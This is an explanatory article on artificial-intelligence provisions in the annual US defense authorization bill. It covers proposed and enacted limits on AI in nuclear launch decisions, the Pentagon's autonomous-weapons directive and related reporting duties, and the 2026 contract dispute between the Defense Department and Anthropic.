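# AI risk provisions in the annual US defense authorization bill

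## How the annual defense bill is made and why AI proposals are attached to it

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the law in which the US Congress, once a year, sets policy for the Department of Defense and authorizes its spending. It covers military pay, shipbuilding, nuclear weapons programs and a great many smaller matters. Each act carries the number of a fiscal year, which begins on October 1 of the calendar year before, so Congress wrote the fiscal 2025 act in 2024. (The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War.)

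Because the bill passes every year, members of Congress also attach proposals that would have little chance of passing alone. Since 2023, a number of these have dealt with risks from artificial intelligence. Members have tried to use the bill to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, protect AI models from theft, write a federal AI testing institute into law, restrict exports of AI chips and override state AI laws, among other things. Some proposals became law, often in a weaker form than their sponsors wanted, and others were dropped in the last weeks of negotiation. The outcome depends largely on who can add or remove a section, and at what stage.

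### From committee draft to signed law

Work on the bill starts around February, when the president sends Congress a budget request, often along with changes in the law that the Department of Defense wants. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees hold hearings, and then each writes its own bill. According to the *Defense Primer* (2025) from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research office, both committees begin in their subcommittees. Each subcommittee's chair offers a draft, known as a mark, and members vote on amendments to it. The full committee then does the same with all the subcommittee drafts and with a draft from its own chair covering matters that belong to no single subcommittee.

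In the House, this last session is public and normally runs for twelve to twenty hours. The Senate committee mostly meets behind closed doors, so outsiders usually learn what its bill says about AI only after the committee has voted. A proposal already in a chair's draft has an advantage because it stays in unless opponents find the votes to remove it, while an amendment needs votes to be added.

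The committees aim to reach this point by late April or May, but they often miss that target. In 2025 they did not finish their drafts until July (Shane 2025, *House panel advances DOD policy bill with sweeping acquisition reforms*).

Any House member may file an amendment to the bill, but the Rules Committee, on which the Speaker's party holds a majority of about two to one, chooses which ones the House will consider on the floor. For the fiscal 2027 bill it allowed at least 316, going by the numbering in the Congressional Record (2026). To get through so many, the chair of the Armed Services Committee groups amendments that neither party opposes into packages, and the House approves each package "en bloc", with one vote.

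An AI amendment can enter the House bill with a few minutes of debate and no recorded vote of its own, so its presence there is weak evidence of support. Even a voice vote on a single amendment is weak evidence. In July 2026, an amendment by Darrell Issa, a California Republican, about admitting private investors to a defense investment program won a voice vote. Members then demanded a recorded vote, and the amendment lost 207 to 224.

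Senators usually settle the terms of debate by unanimous consent, not through a committee that selects amendments, so one senator can hold up an amendment or a whole list of them. If the objections continue, the bill's managers need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to limit debate, a step called cloture. In some years the full Senate never votes on its committee's bill. This happened in 2024, and the negotiators used the committee text as the Senate's position.

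Both chambers must pass the same text before a bill can go to the president, and the final House-Senate negotiation over that text is called the conference. In a formal conference, each chamber names members to a committee, which writes a report that neither chamber can amend. In an informal one, congressional leaders and the two Armed Services Committees negotiate a text and put it into an unrelated bill that has already moved partway through Congress. The fiscal 2025 act passed in a bill that began as a wildlife conservation measure, and the fiscal 2026 act in one about removing a man's remains from a national cemetery in Texas. An AI provision therefore can't be tracked by its original bill number alone.

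The chairs and ranking members (the senior members of the minority party) of the two committees, known in Washington as the Big Four, lead these talks. Their staff do most of the work in private. Members then vote yes or no on the entire text, which runs to several hundred pages, with no separate vote on individual AI sections.

The negotiators publish a joint explanatory statement with the final text, covering the bill provision by provision. A typical entry names a section of the House bill, any similar Senate provision, and whether the agreement includes, changes or drops the section. The statement is the best evidence for this history because it distinguishes sections that were *stripped*, meaning they were in the House or Senate text but not the final act, from those that were only *left out*, meaning they never entered either text. The negotiators rarely explain a deletion there, so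 the motive usually has to come from press reports or the people involved. The statement is not law, but the negotiators sometimes use it to request a briefing on a subject they have just dropped, and the department generally provides one.

Last comes the president, who signs or vetoes the whole. Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 bill, and Congress overrode him.

### Why members attach other bills to it

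The Congressional Research Service counts fiscal 2025 as the 64th consecutive year with a defense authorization act, and the fiscal 2026 act extended the run to 65.

A free-standing bill, which must pass both chambers by itself, has much lower odds of becoming law. In the 2023–2024 Congress, members introduced roughly 16,000 bills and Congress enacted 274 public laws, under 2 percent. The comparison is a little unfair because members introduce many bills they don't expect to pass, and the count misses any bill whose text became law inside a larger one. Sponsors of AI proposals hope their text will become law this way, and in Washington the larger bill is called the "vehicle".

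Floor time explains much of the gap. A free-standing AI bill needs a committee in each chamber to take it up, hours of debate that party leaders would have to take from something else, and usually 60 votes in the Senate. The defense bill gets floor time nearly every year because leaders of both parties want it to pass. In November 2026, the law firm Holland & Knight wrote in Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) that the fiscal 2027 act might again become a main vehicle for technology and national security provisions "that cannot move independently".

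AI proposals also fit the bill because the Department of Defense buys and uses a good deal of AI. A sponsor can often recast a general worry about AI as a question about military systems, which sends the proposal to a committee that is certain to produce a bill that year. However, the resulting provision may apply only to the military. People also disagree about whether the defense bill is a proper place to make AI policy at all.

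Outside groups also time their work to the bill's annual schedule, and three of them recur in the fights over particular provisions. Encode is a youth-founded organization that campaigns for AI safety laws in the states and in Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation is a Washington nonprofit, led by former congressman Brad Carson, that lobbies for safeguards on AI and tighter controls on chip exports. The Center for AI Policy is a small Washington group that drafted and promoted federal legislation against catastrophic AI risks.

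### What a provision can do

An AI provision in the defense act can be anything from a binding ban to a sentence of advice. These provisions take four main forms.

A prohibition can forbid an act or forbid spending money on it. The House voted 232 to 199 to add a prohibition to its fiscal 2027 bill that would ban automated speed cameras on military bases. Drafters often prefer to forbid the spending because auditors can check it, and an official who spends the money anyway may violate the Antideficiency Act, which carries criminal penalties for spending money Congress has not made available. Enforcing a ban on the act alone depends more on inspectors and congressional oversight. Private citizens can seldom sue over either kind, since they must first show a court how the breach injured them.

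A directive orders an official to do something, such as write a policy, set up an office or change a procedure. In the fiscal 2026 act, Congress told the Department of Defense to form a steering committee on the long-term future of AI. If the department ignores a directive, nothing happens automatically. The Armed Services Committees can call the responsible official to a hearing, or they can "fence" money in the next bill, which means holding it back until the department complies. Congress used fencing in the fiscal 2026 act, withholding part of the travel money of the defense secretary's office until the department handed over unedited video of military strikes on suspected drug boats.

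Congress also orders reports and studies. These require only a document, so an order to study a risk does not limit the conduct that creates it. For example, the House rejected, by 175 to 254, an amendment to the fiscal 2027 bill that would have required the defense secretary to submit options for cutting 200,000 civilian jobs (House Republican Cloakroom, *Vote Series I*, 2026). Reports are often late, and lateness brings little more than a complaint from committee staff. A report can still matter because it gives the committees a factual basis for a stronger provision the next year.

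The weakest kinds of provision are the statement of policy, which declares what US policy is, and the sense of Congress, which records an opinion of the members. The fiscal 2025 act has a statement of policy on AI and the control of nuclear weapons. An official who acts against such a statement breaks no enforceable rule. But the sponsor gets wording that both parties have agreed to, which allies and the Defense Department's own lawyers can cite and which can serve as a starting point for a firmer provision.

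How long a provision lasts matters nearly as much as its form. A limit on one fiscal year's funding ends with that year unless Congress renews it, while an amendment to permanent military law stays in force until Congress repeals it.

### Whom the act binds, and how other committees keep things out

Most of the act's provisions give orders to the Secretary of Defense. The act affects AI companies mainly through contracts, when Congress tells the department to buy only from sellers that meet some condition. A company that wants the contract must meet the condition and may have to require its suppliers to meet it too. A developer that sells nothing to the military has no duty under such a provision, however capable its models are.

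Committees other than Armed Services have jurisdiction over rules that would bind every AI developer or chip exporter. The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee handle export controls, and the two Judiciary Committees handle antitrust law. The testing institute is part of the Commerce Department, so it falls under the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. A proposal to override state AI laws would involve the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

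House procedure helps these committees protect their jurisdiction. The Congressional Research Service explains that when an amendment touches another committee's jurisdiction, the House Armed Services Committee typically requires its sponsor to bring a letter from that committee's chair waiving referral. The same requirement applies to text in the underlying draft. It is meant to keep the defense bill from being referred to other committees, which could delay it for weeks. A chair who dislikes an AI proposal can therefore block it by declining to write the letter, without having to defeat it in a vote.

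A sponsor who fails in committee can try again on the floor, if the Rules Committee allows the amendment, or wait for the final talks. When a section falls outside defense, the negotiators by custom ask the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House and Senate committees with jurisdiction whether they accept it. An objection from any one of them normally keeps the section out. Party leaders can overrule the objection, but doing so has political drawbacks for them.

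Negotiators can also add new text at this stage. The rules of both chambers discourage a formal conference from adding provisions that neither chamber passed, but informal talks face no such limit. For example, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late 2026 members of both parties were circulating language on AI chip exports for the final fiscal 2027 bill, and that both the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, spoke in favor of adding restrictions.

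The bill also covers outside subjects other than AI. The House version for fiscal 2027 would require voter identification in federal elections, according to Rodriguez (2026), *House Passes Trump-Backed Military Bill*.

### The four bills, fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2027

| | FY2024 | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House bill / Senate bill | H.R. 2670 / S. 2226 | H.R. 8070 / S. 4638 | H.R. 3838 / S. 2296 | H.R. 8800 / S. 4784 |
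| House committee | 58–1 | 57–1 | 55–2 | approved June 4, 2026 |
| Senate committee | 25–0 | 22–3 | 26–1 | approved June 2026, nine Democrats against |
| House floor, first version | 219–210 | 217–199 | 231–196 | 216–212 |
| Senate floor, first version | 86–11 | no vote | 77–20 | blocked, 50–46 (60 needed) |
| Conference | formal | informal | informal | informal, unfinished |
| Bill that became law | H.R. 2670 | H.R. 5009 | S. 1071 | none yet |
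| Final House vote | 310–118 | 281–140 | 312–112 | none yet |
| Final Senate vote | 87–13 | 85–14 | 77–20 | none yet |
| Signed | Dec 22, 2023 | Dec 23, 2024 | Dec 18, 2025 | not signed |
| Public law | 118-31 | 118-159 | 119-60 | none yet |

In each of the three finished years, the House first passed its own version by a fairly narrow margin and later passed the compromise by a wide one. Roll Call's *House votes overwhelmingly to pass compromise NDAA* (2025) reported that 197 Republicans and 115 Democrats voted for the fiscal 2026 compromise, which authorized $900.6 billion. The first version can pass by pleasing one party, but the compromise needs votes from both, above all in the Senate, and negotiators get them by removing what either party's leaders will not accept. An AI section that either party's leaders oppose is therefore most likely to be removed in these final negotiations, even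 if it passed the House without dispute.

The House passed the bill on Wednesday, July 22, 2026, by 216 to 212, with three members not voting, according to roll call 278 in the Congressional Record. Seven Republicans voted against it and six Democrats voted for it. Press reports disagree about the vote. Rodriguez gave it as 219 to 206 on a Tuesday, with one Republican opposed, but that figure may come from a different vote a day earlier.

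### Where the fiscal 2027 bill stands

As of early December 2026, there is no fiscal 2027 act and no public compromise text. The House committee approved its bill on June 4 after what Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) called "politically charged debates" on subjects including the Iran war. The Senate committee approved its own bill the same month with nine Democrats voting against it, an early bad sign for a bill that usually leaves the committee with hardly any opposition.

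On July 14 the Senate voted 50 to 46 to limit debate on whether to take up the bill, ten votes short of the 60 required (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress*, 2026). Democrats objected to the war in Iran and to the growth in defense spending, according to Breaking Defense's *Senate Democrats block NDAA amid concerns on Iran War, budget topline* (2026). AI was not among the reasons reported. The Republican majority leader, John Thune, supported the bill but switched his vote to no because Senate rules allow only a senator on the winning side to ask for a second vote, according to Aaj TV's *US Senate Democrats block defence bill over Trump's Iran war*. He moved to reconsider the same day (Senate Periodical Press Gallery, 2026).

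Staff of the two committees began to reconcile the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's bill in September. On November 17, the law firm Holland & Knight reported in Legal 500 that the Big Four planned to hold their first meeting the following week and hoped for a compromise text soon after. The firm put the overall level of spending first among the disputes, ahead of Iran. It still thought the bill was likely to become law, though probably only after the negotiators removed or rewrote various partisan House provisions. It also reported that Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, doubted whether Trump would sign a compromise.

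By early December the talks were in their final stage, and leaders of both parties were reportedly considering combining the defense bill with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. Current funding runs out on December 11, and Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that the two chambers had yet to agree on spending totals. Combining the bills would give lawmakers another reason to pass the defense bill, but disputes over government funding could then block it too.

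The defense bill must pass both chambers before January 3, 2027, when this Congress ends and unpassed bills lapse. If it lapses, the committees would have to start again with new bills, under new chairs, in a Congress where Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. The sponsor of any AI section now in H.R. 8800 or S. 4784 would have to get it added again.

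## Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

S. 4784, the Senate committee's fiscal 2027 bill, would forbid the military to use AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Members of Congress have been trying to pass such a rule since April 2023, when they introduced a free-standing bill that died in committee. Their attempts to amend the fiscal 2024 defense bill also failed. The only version that has become law so far is an unenforceable statement of policy in the fiscal 2025 act, enacted in December 2024.

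In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Officers at a command center then send the order as a coded message, and the crews who operate the weapons check the codes before they act. AI could be used in this process to analyze radar and satellite data for signs of an attack, suggest targets, check whether a message is genuine or, in the extreme case, launch a weapon without human involvement. All the proposals since 2023 address that extreme case, but they differ in how many of the earlier steps they cover.

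### The 2023 bill

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act in the House on April 26, 2023, as H.R. 2894. Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, joined him. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Senate version, S. 1394, on May 1 with Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders. The House bill had 20 Democratic and 5 Republican cosponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics' page on the bill. No Republican cosponsored the Senate version.

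The main provision of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* would have barred spending federal money from any fiscal year on using an autonomous weapons system to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch, unless the system was under "meaningful human control". The bill defined that phrase as human control of the selection and engagement of targets and of the time, location and manner of use. It took its definition of "autonomous weapons system" from Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's rules on autonomy in weapons, which covers systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The bill used the definition in force on the day of enactment, so the department could not have narrowed the ban later by rewriting its directive.

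The ban was narrower than the bill's title suggests. It applied only to systems that can pick and strike a target by themselves, not to software that advises a commander or relays a message. It also covered only money spent to use such a system. The section's heading refers to deploying nuclear weapons, but the operative text would not have stopped the department from developing or buying an autonomous launch system.

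Much of the bill consists of findings, which have no legal force. In them, the sponsors argued that nuclear command needs human control and human legal judgment to comply with the law of war, which requires commanders to weigh harm to civilians against military advantage. They also listed official statements that already favored human control. One was a recommendation from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, that the United States "clearly and publicly affirm existing U.S. policy" on this point and seek similar commitments from Russia and China. The Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* has nearly the same findings and the same ban.

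Neither version left committee. The House bill went to the Foreign Affairs Committee as well as Armed Services, probably because of its passages on treaties and other countries, which added an obstacle. The last action in ProPublica's record of the Senate bill, the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*, is its referral to the Armed Services Committee on the day Markey introduced it. BillTrack50's *HR2894* (2023) and *S1394* (2023) list both bills as dead on January 3, 2025, when that Congress ended. Some press accounts from 2026 wrongly describe the bill as having passed.

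### The amendments of 2023

Several members tried to add the sponsors' proposal to the fiscal 2024 defense bill, which was already moving through Congress, rather than wait for the committees to take up the separate bill.

The most modest proposal came in the House Armed Services Committee in June 2023, when Jeff Jackson, a North Carolina Democrat, asked for a report on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the network that carries warnings to the president and orders back to the forces. His request was part of an en bloc package with other items on strategic forces (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023).

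Lieu went further with an amendment for the House floor. Fox News reported that four other Democrats and two Republicans, Juan Ciscomani of Arizona and Zach Nunn of Iowa, supported it. The amendment was a directive rather than a ban on spending. Lieu filed the first version at the end of June as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10* (2023). It would have required the Secretary of Defense to ensure that "meaningful human control is required to launch any nuclear weapon", and it defined such control in almost the same way as the April bill. The duty applied to the launch itself, whether or not the machine involved counted as an autonomous weapon.

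On July 10 Lieu replaced this text with a revised *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10*, which kept only the sentence about the Secretary's duty and dropped the definition. This change would have left the Defense Department to decide what meaningful human control requires.

Members had filed more than 1,300 amendments by then, and the Rules Committee had to choose among them. The House Committee on Rules' *Providing for Consideration of the Bill (H.R. 2670)* (2023), dated July 12, lists no amendment by Lieu. A day later the committee allowed 80 more amendments in *Providing for Further Consideration of the Bill (H.R. 2670)* (2023), but none were his.

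The committee did not explain the omission. It allowed other amendments on AI, one by Buck on overlapping AI offices in the Defense Department and one by Marc Molinaro, a New York Republican, for a study of how adversaries' AI could exploit weaknesses in US military systems. The committee's Democrats did not press for Lieu's amendment. They offered 31 motions to allow other proposals and lost each one 4 to 9. One of those proposals was to abolish US nuclear weapons, but none was on human control of them.

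The House therefore never voted on Lieu's amendment, so its bill had no such section for negotiators to keep or drop.

Markey filed more than a dozen Senate amendments to the defense bill that July, including one based on the April bill, according to Fox News (2023). Others would have moved money from nuclear weapons to vaccine research, which was unlikely to win Republican support for the amendments as a group. The Senate passed its own defense bill the same month.

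Lieu tried again in September, on the House's defense spending bill. His *Amendment to H.R. 4365, as Reported* (2023) would have forbidden the use of money from that bill, but not from others, to launch a nuclear weapon "without meaningful human control", again without defining the phrase.

None of these bans seems to have become law. In December 2024 Sunny Gandhi, a vice president of the advocacy group Encode, said that until then there had been "zero laws governing AI use in nuclear weapons systems". The quote is from *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode's press release welcoming section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 act.

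### Section 1638

The two parts of Section 1638 are in tension. The first, according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*), is a sense of Congress that is mostly favorable to AI. Congress sees opportunities to use AI to make strategic communications and early warning networks more secure, to plan more efficiently and so reduce the risk of collateral damage, and to model how weapons work without test explosions. It adds that the military must take particular care not to make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

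The second part is a statement of policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It lists three ways this could happen: through how weapons systems function, through "the validation of communications from command authorities", and by weakening the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". Under that principle, a person has to act before anything happens, so a system may not go ahead merely because nobody has stopped it.

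The section's title mentions only the use of AI "to support strategic deterrence". The title alone suggests that the section endorses AI in the nuclear forces, and about half of the text does.

Encode says it helped develop key parts of the provision, worked with the offices of both Armed Services Committees and led a coalition that included former defense officials, arms control experts and AI safety researchers. It names Markey, Lieu and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, as the provision's champions in Congress. If so, two sponsors of the 2023 ban settled for a statement of policy the following year. The account is plausible, but it comes from Encode itself, and negotiators do not credit outside groups in a joint explanatory statement.

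Section 1638 is a statement of policy and creates no duty to keep the final authorization of a nuclear strike under human control. Encode therefore overstates its effect when it claims in its press release that the section keeps this decision "firmly under human control".

The two texts use different verbs, cover different machines and ask for different things from people.

| | 2023 bill (H.R. 2894 and S. 1394) | Section 1638, enacted 2024 |
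|---|---|---|
| Operative words | no funds "may be obligated or expended" | AI "should not compromise" safeguards |
| Machines covered | an "autonomous weapons system" | "artificial intelligence efforts" |
| Steps covered | launching; selecting or engaging targets for a launch | working of the weapons; checking of orders; carrying out the president's decision |
| Human role | control of targets, time, location and manner of use | "positive human actions" |
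| Key terms defined | yes | no |
| Legal form | prohibition on spending | statement of policy |
| Legal consequence of a breach | possible violation of the Antideficiency Act | none |
| Duration | every fiscal year | no end date |

The enacted text is broader in that it covers AI of any kind in the nuclear forces, while the 2023 bill was about weapons that act alone. But the enacted standard is much softer. An official can add AI to the message-checking process and maintain that the safeguard is at least as strong as before, and the section contains no test for judging that claim. It calls for a person only in executing an order the president has already given.

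### A false launch order

Suppose software in a missile launch center checks incoming messages, and one day it accepts a false message as a genuine presidential order. Crews train to act on validated orders, so this crew turns its keys. People have then taken the last step in a launch that no president decided to order.

The 2023 bill would probably not have covered this case. Message-checking software cannot engage a target without the crew, so it is not an autonomous weapons system as Directive 3000.09 defines one. The bill applied the phrase "meaningful human control" only to systems that already counted as autonomous weapons, so this software would probably fall outside it, even though a lawyer could fairly argue that the crew lacked such control because the false message had already fixed the target and the time. The bill also banned spending on the use of a system to launch, whereas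 the money here went toward checking messages.

Even if the ban applied, punishment would be unlikely, because the Antideficiency Act's criminal penalties are for officials who break it knowingly and willfully. A software error would not meet that standard. The ban would have had its main effect years earlier, when a department lawyer or contracting officer reviewed a proposed system and refused to approve funding. Congress's auditors could have raised the same objection.

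Lieu's amendment would have come closer, at least in its June version. The Secretary of Defense would have had to ensure human control of the target and time of any nuclear launch, and in this example no person with authority chose either. Lieu removed the definition of human control from the July version, so the department could have argued that the crew exercised enough control by turning the keys.

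Section 1638 describes the example almost exactly. If the software uses AI, its error compromised the validation of a message from command authorities, contrary to declared US policy. An ordinary software fault would fall outside the section, which covers only AI. Even if AI was involved, no official would have violated an enforceable rule, and the Armed Services Committees could respond only by holding a hearing or restricting funds. The section is probably most useful before an accident, when an engineer or lawyer inside the department could cite it as a reason to keep a person in the checking process.

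None of these texts does much to prevent a different failure, in which AI misreads sensor data and reports an attack that is not happening, and the president orders a launch in response. Because humans would make the decision and carry it out, the 2023 ban would not apply and the launch would satisfy Lieu's amendment. Section 1638 offers only general language about safeguards and care, and Encode notes that the policy allows AI in early warning.

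### Whether a law is needed

The Defense Department already had a policy when Lieu and Markey introduced their bill, and the bill quoted it. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of nuclear policy, the Biden administration committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. This policy is broader than section 1638 because "informing" also covers the warnings and analysis a president relies on.

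In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in Lima, Peru, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The compromise text of the fiscal 2025 act, released a few weeks later, included a statement of policy that Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* described as the same position.

Given this record, a statute can look redundant. Fox News described the 2023 bill as a way to codify existing Pentagon policy and reported that senior military leaders said they were already following the principle. Its evidence for the second point was weaker than it sounds, because it cited AI advisers at Central Command who were discussing tactical decisions. Central Command runs operations in the Middle East, not the nuclear forces. A skeptic of the statute could also argue that a legal definition might become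 outdated, or make officials wary of software that would help detect attacks or protect communications.

Supporters of a statute reply that a president or defense secretary can change a policy by order. A Nuclear Posture Review sets out the policy of the administration that writes it, and Biden left office two months after he met Xi. The Lima statement did not bind either government.

Events in 2026 strengthened this reply. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy on January 9 requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which led to a public dispute with the AI company Anthropic. On June 5, President Trump told the department to rewrite Directive 3000.09. Liang does not report any change to the rule on nuclear launches, but the department is now revising the directive whose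 definition the 2023 bill would have frozen, and it can do so without a vote in Congress.

Congress has set binding limits on the executive in other nuclear matters. Every year since fiscal 2017 it has forbidden the Air Force to deploy fewer than 400 intercontinental ballistic missiles, a number that the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* calls arbitrary. In the fiscal 2026 act it moved the requirement into Title 10, the permanent body of military law. Section 1638 only declares human control to be national policy, so an administration could abandon the principle without breaking the law, though contradicting the policy could be embarrassing.

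### The fiscal 2026 act and the fiscal 2027 bill

Congress does not appear to have addressed the subject in the fiscal 2026 act. The Federation of American Scientists does not mention AI in its overview of the act's nuclear provisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised five of the act's AI provisions, none of which concerns nuclear weapons. Both sources are selective and could have missed a minor provision. Section 1638 has no end date, so it did not need renewal.

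The ban returned in June 2026 as a clause in the Senate Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2027 bill. According to Liang, the clause would categorically prohibit using autonomous systems and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang traces the idea to the proposal by Markey, Lieu, Beyer and Buck. The clause is part of a larger set of rules on autonomous weapons, which largely follows a bill that Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, and Chris Coons of Delaware introduced on June 8. The Republican majority agreed to include the language in the base text of its draft, so the Democrats did not have to pass it as an amendment.

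Republican support for the clause does not reflect a wider turn toward nuclear restraint. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026), the same bill would authorize two new theater-range nuclear weapons and reinforce the ban on reducing the missile force.

The new clause prohibits conduct that section 1638 only disapproves of. Unlike the 2023 ban, it covers AI that is not part of an autonomous weapon, and it covers detonation as well as launch. But the meaning of "decision" could be disputed. In the example of the false order, the department could say that the software only checked a message and the crew decided to turn the keys. A critic could say that the software in effect made the decision, since no president had made one. The clause would clearly forbid a system built to launch on its own, but it might not forbid one that gives people false grounds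 for launching.

The clause also omits targeting, which the 2023 bill partly covered. On June 2, Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat on the committee, had introduced a separate bill that would ban using AI to target nuclear weapons. As Liang describes it, her ban is wider than the 2023 language, which covered only autonomous systems outside human control. The committee did not adopt it. Gillibrand was one of the nine Democrats who voted against the committee's bill, which passed 18 to 9, though the vote alone does not show that she opposed the bill for this reason.

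The case for Gillibrand's ban is that a president with a few minutes to decide in a crisis would pick from options that planners had prepared. If AI had chosen the targets in those options, the president might do little more than sign off on a machine's plan, even though a human would formally have made the decision.

However, planners can use AI to compare options and estimate civilian deaths, and in section 1638 Congress named more efficient planning to reduce collateral damage as a benefit. A complete ban would reverse part of what Congress declared in 2024. A narrower rule might let AI analyze targets in peacetime planning but forbid it to choose them during a crisis, though someone would have to define the line between analysis and choice.

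The House Armed Services Committee has taken a lighter approach. It would tell the department to update its own directive, in Liang's words with "more deference to the Pentagon". In June, Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, filed a much broader amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The systems it listed included those that would enable even the "semiautonomous" delivery or use of a nuclear weapon. Read literally, that phrase could cover the guidance of existing missiles.

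The negotiators now working on the final bill have a nuclear prohibition from the Senate committee but nothing as specific from the House committee. The full Senate has not voted on the prohibition, and Liang calls the prospects of the weapons rules as a whole uncertain. If the negotiators drop the prohibition, section 1638 will remain the only federal law on the subject.

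## Rules for autonomous weapons

The nuclear clause in S. 4784 is one part of a longer set of rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets on their own once a person has activated them. No federal statute specifically limits how the US military uses such weapons. The limits are in Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department wrote and can change. In the fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 acts, Congress did not change the directive's content and only required the department to report when it changes the directive, approves a weapon under it or waives its review. After a public dispute between the department and the AI company Anthropic in early 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed putting the rules themselves into law.

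### What the directive requires

The department first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and, according to accounts from mid-2026, last updated it in January 2023. Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track targets by itself, but it attacks only those that a person has selected.

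*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads the rule as requiring human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why the military uses a weapon. The rule does not require a person to approve every shot. On Sayler's reading, a person can assess the area, decide to deploy the weapon and then leave it to operate.

A commander might send drones to search ten square kilometers of desert for half an hour and destroy any air defense radar they find. Even if nobody looks at the individual radars before the drones strike, the order could satisfy the directive, because a person chose the area, the period and the kind of target after considering what else was there. The same order over a city probably would not. The department itself decides whether an order complies, and Liang notes that "appropriate levels" has lacked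 a clear definition. The vagueness lets the department adjust the standard to the weapon and the place, but it makes a breach hard to prove.

The directive also sets up a senior review in two stages. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the military fields it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. When there is an urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review.

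A directive is an order from the department's leadership to its own staff, who risk discipline if they ignore it. Congress does not vote on it, and the department can change it without the public comment period that civilian agencies usually need to change a regulation. If Congress put part of the directive into a statute, the department would need another act of Congress to change that part.

### The reporting duties

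Congress added one duty to report on the directive in each of the last three defense acts.

| Act | Section | What the department must give the defense committees | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 | 251 | a briefing on any change to Directive 3000.09, with a description and the reasons | 30 days after the change |
| FY2025 | 1066 | a report on lethal autonomous weapons it approved or deployed, including any that received a waiver | every year through December 31, 2029 |
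| FY2026 | 1061 | a written notice of each waiver, with the reasons, the weapon and the expected duration | 30 days after the waiver |

The fiscal 2024 requirement covers only changes to the rules, so the committees would not learn from it about weapons the department approved under existing rules. The fiscal 2025 report covers those approvals, but only once a year. Section 1061 requires the department to notify the committees of a waiver within a month. The notice must be unclassified but can include a classified annex.

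All three duties apply after the fact, so the military could use a weapon in combat before the committees learn that the weapon skipped the review. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the department does not have to report when a waiver outlasts its expected duration, and that waivers from earlier years might not appear in the annual report. They suggest that Congress require notice of extensions and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

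Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the department has complied, because the briefings, reports and notices go to the committees and not to the public. Basumallik and colleagues described the three duties in July 2026 but did not mention any report or notice that the department had delivered.

### The dispute with Anthropic and the order to rewrite the directive

Companies that sell AI models often limit by contract what customers may do with them. Hegseth's January 9 order requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" was meant to end such limits in defense contracts. In the accompanying strategy memo, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that an AI system does not do what its users intend. According to Lawfare, he also described "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely" as a core part of the department's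 definition of responsible AI. The ethical principles the department adopted in 2020 were broader and included the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance inside the United States. Townhall (2026) reported that the company argued the technology was not reliable enough for such weapons. In February and March, the department responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions. It labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which can shut a firm out of defense work, and Anthropic sued.

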